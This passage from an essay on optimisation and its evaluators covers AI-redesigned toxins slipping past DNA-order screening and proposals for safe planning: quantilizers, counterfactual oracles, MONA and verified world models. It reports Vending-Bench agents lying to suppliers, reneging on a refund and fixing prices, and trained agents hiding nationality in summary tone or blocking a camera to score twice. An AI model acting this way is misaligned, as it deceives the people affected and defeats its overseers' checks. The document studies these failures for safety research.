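The team didn't train the models on viruses that infect people. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, Kovac quotes two public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who commend this but say that someone could partly undo it by training the models further. They say it is unclear how easy that would be and how much of the missing ability it would restore. Leaving out the data therefore makes misuse harder by an unknown amount, but can't be assumed to prevent it.

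### Screening orders for DNA

A design file can't infect or poison anyone until someone makes the molecule it describes. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, so the order is a good place to stop a dangerous design. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls it a "key choke point" because digital designs become physical instructions there. Many suppliers run software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences.

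That software is also an evaluator, which scores designs by their similarity to a list. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends largely on the shape it folds into. Different chains can fold into much the same shape, so similarity to the list only partly measures what a protein does. A designer might change the chain enough to make it look unfamiliar but keep the shape and the harmful function.

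In a study that *Science* published in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins known to be dangerous, then checked whether biosecurity screening software flagged the results. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says that most of the redesigned versions of one toxin might have evaded screening. The screening tools varied in performance, and some could not reliably detect redesigned proteins.

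The researchers did the whole experiment on computers, so they used another scoring model to estimate how many of the redesigned proteins would still be harmful. Some of the proteins that the software missed may do nothing. The software still had a real weakness, because it missed proteins that were dangerous according to the best available predictions.

For ten months, the team worked confidentially with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on software patches. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the patches improved the detection of risky designs. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the team delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the patches. The team then withheld the most sensitive data and code. It let researchers apply for access through a non-profit organisation that checks who they are and what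 they plan to do.

Screening will need more patches of this kind as design tools improve. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, proposes that screening should predict what a sequence does rather than check what it resembles. It argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small part of the vast number of possible proteins to work, and models can learn those limits. It suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving later to the more complex ways microbes cause disease. A screener that predicted function would leave a much smaller gap between what it measures and what a sequence does, but any errors in its predictions would become errors in the screening.

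Even a perfect screener can stop only the orders that go through it. Pappas describes screening by many suppliers as voluntary, and Xinhua reports that Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require it. Their case is strong, because someone placing a dangerous order needs to find only one company that doesn't check.

### Recall, self-copying and the file

Three properties mostly determine how open a physical design is. They are easy to confuse because the most dangerous designs do badly on all three.

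| Design | Can its makers recall it? | Does it copy itself? | Could the file enable serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved tone circuit | Yes, by reprogramming the chip | No | No |
| ST5 antenna | Only before launch | No | No |
| TPU circuit | Yes, but slowly and at great cost | No | Very unlikely |
| *E. coli* phage | Not reliably after release | Yes, where it finds its host | Unlikely |
| Redesigned toxin | Only stock that they can trace | No | Yes, if someone can get it made |
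| Virus that infects people | Not after release | Yes | Yes, if someone can get it made |

*Recall* depends on knowing where every copy is and being able to reach it, as Google can with the TPUs it keeps in data centres. It can work for hardware but costs far more than for software. In December 1994, Intel offered to replace its Pentium processors because a fault in their division circuit gave slightly wrong answers for some numbers, and it set aside $475 million to cover the cost. A proof that the circuit divided correctly would have cost much less.

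*Self-copying* means that the makers no longer control the number of copies, as they do with antennas. If every infected bacterium released 100 phages and each of them found a new host, one phage would have 100 million descendants after four rounds. In practice a phage runs out of hosts, which is one reason phages are a much safer place to start than viruses of people or animals. Copying also introduces errors. If one in 200 of those descendants had a change in its DNA, half a million would differ from the design that the laboratory tested. Natural selection would favour whichever spread best, which is a second search with no evaluator that anyone chose.

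The *file* matters separately because people can copy it for free, even after every object made from it has been destroyed. For an antenna this is harmless. For a toxin, the file may be the hardest part to obtain, and keeping every molecule inside a secure laboratory gives no protection if the file leaks. Screening orders can still limit the damage from a toxin, because it doesn't copy itself, but one missed order for a contagious virus could be enough to start an outbreak.

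The same distinction applies to the models that write the files. Anyone can download Evo 2. According to Stanford University, Hie's reasons for releasing it include faster medical research and better defences against natural and man-made outbreaks. Hie also argues that existing pathogens are a greater danger than AI designs because they are easier to get and make. That is a good argument about today's models, especially if eukaryote is right about how little they depart from nature, but it is a weaker basis for policy on future ones because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND, whom Pappas interviewed, says researchers don't have a good sense of how quickly early signs of an ability to design viruses would turn into the full ability.

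### From simulation to limited release

The order of the tests matters because each one lets the design affect more of the world than the one before. A user can run them in the following order and stop at the first failure.

1. **Decide whether the file should exist.** If the file itself could enable serious harm, every later test comes too late. The people who run the search have to exclude such designs before it starts, or restrict who can see the results.
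2. **Simulate the winner with variations.** Change its dimensions slightly, along with the temperature, the supply voltage and anything else that will vary in use. If a tiny change ruins the score, the design probably relies on a coincidence in the simulator.
3. **Prove what can be proved.** For a digital circuit, this means showing that it computes the intended function for every input. Designs without such a specification need more physical testing.
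4. **Build several copies and test them somewhere else.** Use parts from different batches, other instruments and another room, and run the test for much longer than the search did. This would have exposed both the evolved radio and the oscillators that needed a soldering iron.
5. **Test it in its surroundings.** Put the antenna on the spacecraft, or run the chip with a failed fan. Keep an organism in a sealed laboratory with the other species it might meet, follow it for many generations, and check its descendants as well as the original.
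6. **Release a few copies that people can find and take back.** If they behave well, increase the number in stages, as engineers do with an infrastructure rule. This works for antennas and chips. A self-copying design may not stay at the number released, so the trial is limited only if something outside the design limits it, such as a nutrient that the organism needs and only its keepers supply. Without a limit of that kind, the sealed laboratory is the last place where a mistake is reversible.

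## Action plans

An antenna or a phage affects the world once somebody makes it, but the search that finds it compares only shapes or strings of DNA. A search for an action plan compares effects. Its evaluator takes a series of steps, predicts what the world will be like after people carry them out, and scores that prediction:

**score = U(M(plan))**

Here M is the scoring model, which makes the prediction, and U scores some parts of that prediction. The evaluation can miss an effect because M doesn't predict it or because U doesn't score it. If U doesn't score staffing, a planner could correctly forecast that an emergency ward will have only two nurses left and still give the plan full marks, and a better forecast wouldn't change the result.

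Unlike most artifacts, a plan can also raise its score by rearranging anything within its reach, including people, money and buildings. A sorting program, for example, can't get faster by taking staff from a hospital. A plan therefore often uses things that its score leaves out, which tends to make the correlation in the selection formula negative.

Some plans can affect very little. FM Logistic's routes, for example, only change where someone in a warehouse walks next. A plan for a whole district could use anything in it.

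### Vaccinating 10,000 people in 30 days

This example is invented. A health district wants to vaccinate 10,000 people in 30 days and scores plans by the number of doses given. A nurse gives 25 doses a day, or 750 in the 30 days, and watches each patient for allergic reactions afterwards. The district has six vaccination nurses. A search comes up with five plans:

| Plan | Doses | What it uses up |
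|---|---|---|
| A: the six vaccination nurses | 4,500 | Nothing else |
| B: A plus five retired nurses, after ten days' training | 7,000 | Extra wages |
| C: A plus eight of the hospital's ten emergency nurses | 10,000 | Emergency care |
| D: the six nurses skip the watch for reactions and give 55 doses a day | 9,900 | Patients' safety |
| E: A plus the seven nurses who visit housebound patients | 9,750 | Care for the housebound |

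Plan C wins and leaves the emergency wards without nurses. The district then subtracts 50 doses from a plan's score for every day that an emergency nurse is away. Plan C loses 8 × 30 × 50 = 12,000 doses and falls to −2,000, so Plan D wins. The district next bans skipping the watch for reactions, and Plan E wins. Plan B comes first only after the district also protects home visits.

The first correction lowers the best dose count by 100 and the second by 150, so both seem to have little effect. The third lowers it by 2,750. A real search would consider far more than five plans, and many of those that take something from somebody might still beat Plan B.

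Plan B would reach 10,000 doses on day 41. If the district set the 30-day deadline only because a month sounded reasonable, the eleven extra days may do very little harm, but the score excludes all doses after day 30.

A plan could also give 5,000 people two doses each. The district could fix that by counting people instead of doses, but this wouldn't bring back the emergency nurses.

### The case that the search itself is dangerous

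Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the same pattern with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine with no mind that repeatedly resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user who wants to get their mother out of a burning building sets the machine to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

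Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes everything the wisher values, because nobody can list in advance all the routes to an outcome. A note added in 2024 says that the essay is about how much people would have to build into a powerful AI's goals, not whether the AI could understand human values.

The result depends on how strongly the machine favours some outcomes over others. Suppose that without the machine, firefighters have a one in ten chance of rescuing the mother, and the chance of an explosion that throws her clear of the building is one in a million. If the machine only rejects futures in which she is still inside after 20 minutes, a rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the machine favours it by more than that factor, for example by heavily rewarding each extra metre between her and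 the building. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against extreme selection pressure than against every incomplete goal.

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) argues that even a system that only prints text can be dangerous. Veedrac tells a story about a language model with no goals of its own and no memory between questions. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model prints a few lines of code that would query the model for ideas, query it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run all the programs. The user decides not to run the code. Veedrac then imagines that, if the user had run it, the programs could have copied and improved themselves until they pursued paperclips without limit.

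The model in Veedrac's story prints code that sets up an agent because that code is a very good answer to the question, not because the model has a goal of becoming an agent. Veedrac thinks that any system good enough at general tasks will make dangerous options available, and that banning agents only moves the danger elsewhere. Advice on running a paperclip factory might lead to self-replicating machines, and advice on better computers might help somebody else build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's essay is about searching through possible futures, but Veedrac's model can give such an answer without searching.

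Part of Veedrac's story has come true. In both coding agents and AlphaEvolve, software calls language models in a loop. Such loops are now routine and have not led to the runaway growth the story describes. But AlphaEvolve tests its candidates in a restricted setting against a fixed evaluator, while the code in the story would have tried every idea directly on the world.

A more abstract version of the argument uses a hypothetical list of every plan that would cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Many of the plans near the top would involve gathering money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any goal, and most ways of gathering them would harm something people care about. A system that only read out the list would be dangerous even if it had no bad intentions. Checking each plan might be impractical. If one effective plan in 100 million were harmless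 and each review took ten hours, finding it would take more than 100,000 years of reviewing.

The argument that an AI trying to cure cancer would seize resources also seems to apply to winning a chess game or proving the Riemann hypothesis. AI has done both without seizing resources, the second in the Lean proof that Alpöge published in November 2026. The best explanation for why curing cancer would be different is probably that a chess program searches over moves and a proof search over steps in a logic, and neither search includes hospitals or bank accounts. If so, the danger depends more on what a plan is allowed to use than on how difficult the goal is.

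### The case for bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even AI systems far more capable than people could safely provide planning services if developers organised them as engineers organise design work. One component discusses the project with the client, another turns the discussion into a technical specification, and a third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Other tools screen the results before anyone builds anything. No component has the task of optimising its own structure or the state of the world. Drexler expects strong optimisation to remove work outside a component's task, because such work wastes resources.

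In the vaccination example, an official would give a scheduling tool a list of the nurses, rooms and money it could use. The tool couldn't propose Plan C or Plan E because the emergency nurses and home visitors wouldn't be on the list. It could still propose Plan D, which needs no extra staff, unless the official also specified how nurses must give the vaccine.

Drexler applies the same approach to much broader goals. Nate Soares had warned that an AI system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system that whole task. Medical research already consists of many separate jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling cells and choosing which projects to fund, and patients, doctors and regulators oversee the parts that affect people.

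People would also choose among the plans. Drexler expects leaders to keep control of strategic decisions because these are rarely too urgent for a person to make, and because an AI system that could make an excellent decision could equally well suggest several excellent options. The options could have different costs, benefits and risks, so the system wouldn't need to combine these into one number.

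An adviser might still manipulate the person who chooses. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the client adopts it, and an honest description gives a 50% chance of adoption while a misleading one gives 90%. If developers optimise the adviser for results, the honest description scores 50 on average and the misleading one scores 90. Drexler proposes scoring the advice by how well it would work if the client followed it. Both descriptions then score 100, so misleading the client doesn't raise the score.

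Drexler thinks human choice leaves some problems unsolved. Systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results, just as false news can go viral and unhealthy food can stimulate the appetite. Companies that compete for customers may also prefer advice that appeals to people over advice that works. Developers can remove the incentive to deceive by scoring advice on the condition that somebody follows it, but they have to choose to score it that way.

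### Where the two sides part

The dispute depends partly on whether reviewers can foresee what a plan will do. Anyone who reads Plan C can see the problem, but a longer plan might borrow each emergency nurse for a few shifts, spread over thousands of lines of a rota, with no line that mentions an empty ward. Drexler would have other AI tools look for harmful consequences and report them to the reviewers. That should help with harms that somebody has thought of, or that resemble things people have objected to before, but is less likely to help with an effect that nobody recognises as harmful until it happens.

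The two sides also disagree about whether hard goals can be split. Scheduling clinics splits well because the parts affect one another in a few known ways. Yudkowsky and alexei want a limited AI for preventing a catastrophe from other AI systems, which is much harder to split. Each step would depend on how governments and rival companies reacted to the last one, and a tool that handled only one step couldn't take that into account. Splitting can also hide a problem that arises only when two tasks are combined. If separate tools plan the vaccine deliveries and the patient transport, each plan may stay within its own limits while both rely on the same ten drivers.

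The plans that searches have found so far support Drexler's view, because systems like FM Logistic's produce useful plans from a short list of allowed moves. These plans provide little evidence about goals that people can't yet split into smaller ones.

### Agents that ran a business for profit

In 2025, the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200, while a human tester finished with $844. Every model failed in some runs, mostly through incompetence. In one run, the model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

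In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business and scores only the final bank balance. The best earlier model averaged about $5,500. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and that it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it organised price-fixing with its rivals. The bank balance included the money gained or saved but not the harm to customers and suppliers.

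The model was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, so it may partly have been following an extreme instruction. It also seemed to recognise at times that it was in a simulation. The results therefore don't show how it would treat real customers under ordinary instructions. But they fit the pattern in the vaccination example, in which a better planner finds more ways to raise its score by sacrificing things the score doesn't measure.

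They also suggest why people might miss problems when they review plans. Anyone who read the model's messages would recognise a broken promise, but an agent that runs a business for a year sends thousands of messages, and the unpaid refund was worth only a few dollars.

### Taking a good-enough plan

If the highest-scoring plans tend to do the most damage, a user could stop asking for the highest score. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* describes systems that choose at random from the more effective actions instead of always taking the most effective one. In its example, an AI is told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible in a year. A maximiser might take over another supercomputer, while a person would do something reasonable.

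A quantilizer's protection against harmful plans comes from the pool it draws from. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans that health officials ordinarily propose would empty an emergency ward, and a quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth of those plans. Even if every harmful plan is in that tenth, the chance of picking one is one in 100. A maximiser might pick a harmful plan every time. The quantilizer loses this protection if the pool comes from a search that has already learned to produce plans like C, D and E.

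*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) deals with a searcher that may be pursuing its own goals. The user decides what score is good enough, then picks a random hash function, which gives every possible plan a random-looking number. The user accepts only good-enough plans with one particular number, so the searcher can't choose which of the good-enough plans are acceptable.

Suppose a trillion plans are good enough, 1,000 of those are dangerous, and the formula gives each plan a number from 1 to 10 million. About 100,000 good-enough plans will have the winning number. The chance that any dangerous plan has it is at most 1,000 divided by 10 million, or one in 10,000. The method needs the range of numbers to be much larger than the number of dangerous plans and much smaller than the number of good-enough ones.

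Nobody knows either number for a real problem, and Fischer admits that how to choose the range in practice is unsolved. If the searcher returns nothing, the user may be tempted to accept more numbers, but the searcher may be holding back an answer until the user does. Fischer suggests comparing several searchers, although they might all adopt the same strategy.

A commenter on the article objects that many plans do harm by leaving something out. In the commenter's example, an AI produces a plan for curing cancer that stores its data in an unsecured database. Strangers download the AI from the database, remove its safeguards and use it for whatever they like. The plan omits a password, as many ordinary plans would, but contains nothing malicious.

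The lottery does little about harms this common. If half of the good-enough plans use an unsecured database, about 50,000 of the 100,000 winning plans do too, and a hostile searcher can return any of them. Even a searcher that chose at random would return such a plan half the time. The user could widen the range of numbers until only one or two plans were likely to win. That would remove nearly all the slack, but each winning plan would still have a 50% chance of using an unsecured database.

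Fischer accepts that the method only prevents deliberate selection of rare, dangerous plans. Fischer thinks accidents and human hackers should be easier to deal with, for example by separating the AI from the computers that carry out its plan. Fischer also limits the method to goals modest enough that most good-enough plans don't involve gaining power. In the vaccination example, if 7,000 doses is good enough, four plans qualify and three of them hurt somebody, so choosing among them at random would be a poor safeguard.

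Another approach is to define "good enough" for several results at once. *Aspiration-based designs*, from the SatisfIA project, describes agents that keep results within stated limits instead of maximising anything. The district could ask for between 7,000 and 8,000 doses with at least eight emergency nurses on duty. That would rule out Plan C, which leaves too few emergency nurses, and Plans D and E, which leave enough nurses but give too many doses. If Plan E borrowed four home visitors instead of seven, it would give 7,500 doses and meet both limits.

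### Answers that nobody reads

Reviewers need forecasts of a plan's effects to judge it. But an AI system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make self-fulfilling ones, like the performative forecasts described earlier, and might even manipulate its readers into giving it more control.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. On a small, random share of occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, it gains nothing by influencing readers, provided that it can't manipulate the machine that scores it.

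In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the prediction, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when people saw the prediction, because it kept predicting what the company would have earned if nobody had seen it.

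If the network had been rewarded for accuracy in the public cases, it could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing that forecast would have inflated the company's profit by three-quarters.

This is useful for warnings. If the district asks how long emergency patients will wait under Plan C, it wants to know what would happen if nobody heard the warning, so that it can prevent long waits. But the oracle can learn from cases where its answer is hidden only if somebody carries out the plan anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that to ask whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. That may be acceptable for a small, repeated decision, but not for a single plan that could cause deaths.

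*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) puts the hidden cases, in which nobody reads the answer, only in the system's planning model. The system works out the best answer for that imagined world, so nobody has to throw away real answers or carry out a harmful plan to score it. However, the forecast can be no better than the model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people already believe are safe. Like the Provability Oracle, it limits how much the AI can communicate, since choosing among the five vaccination plans would convey less than three bits. But the people who wrote the list would have to know that all five plans were safe, and would then have little need for a safeguard.

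### Approving steps instead of outcomes

An AI agent usually learns a plan by trying actions and receiving rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns to choose actions that lead to the highest total reward over all the later steps. An early action that looks harmless can therefore raise the total reward by making a later trick possible.

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), removes that incentive. For each action, the agent earns only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, and must not base it on what happened afterwards. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

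The team at Google DeepMind compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
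- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Given two otherwise identical applications, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
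- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice. With MONA, it pushed one box into the hole and stopped.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for the box-pushing task from the team's released data. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

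Those figures came from an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with a learned model that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. With the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of cases. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably not trained for long enough. The result is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would still prevent cheating once the agent became competent.

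Whether approval prevents cheating depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the team based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent quickly learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. An overseer who grades plans by running them through a simulator could recreate this problem.

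MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. Suppose an agent in the vaccination example asks an official to approve moving eight nurses to the clinics, and the official doesn't know where those nurses normally work. The request looks useful, so the official approves it, and the emergency wards lose their staff. MONA would give the agent no incentive to hide this by first rewriting the rota, but the official would still have to foresee what the transfer would do. The method therefore works best if people can divide a plan into steps small enough to judge.

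MONA also keeps the agent from learning brilliant strategies that the overseer can't understand, along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake, and doubt that MONA could have found it. They developed MONA for later systems whose cheating people might miss, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought people could still detect and correct.

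### Proofs about a model of the world

A user might prefer a proof to a reviewer's judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model of how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that produces a guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance that the AI will violate the specification.

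The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, assume the worst about anything uncertain. This is a much smaller task than modelling the whole world.

Suppose the district specifies that the emergency wards must have at least eight of their ten nurses on duty. Its world model assumes that each nurse is absent one day in 20, independently of the others. A verifier could prove that a plan that leaves all ten nurses at the hospital has about a 1.2% chance of a shortage on any given day. It would reject Plan C, which leaves only two.

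In a flu outbreak, this guarantee would fail even though the proof is still valid. Nurses catch flu from one another, so many could be absent at once, and the true chance of a shortage could be much higher than 1.2%. A more cautious world model could account for outbreaks, but only if someone thought to include them.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model people and living things precisely enough to get strong guarantees about the physical world. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that confining agents to safe actions works in games and other well-understood settings, but that in the real world there are usually so many ways to do something that a safe boundary is hard to draw. These objections are strongest for guarantees about whole societies. For a warehouse or a chip, engineers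 already have models good enough to make a proof useful.

Letting the world model improve with experience may solve part of the problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can analyse formally, and refine them as they act. Such an agent could detect when events depart from its specification and adjust its actions. In the district, it could learn from the staffing records that absences cluster during an outbreak and recalculate the risk. But Plans D and E would still pass, because both leave the emergency nurses where they are and the specification doesn't mention allergic reactions or home visits.
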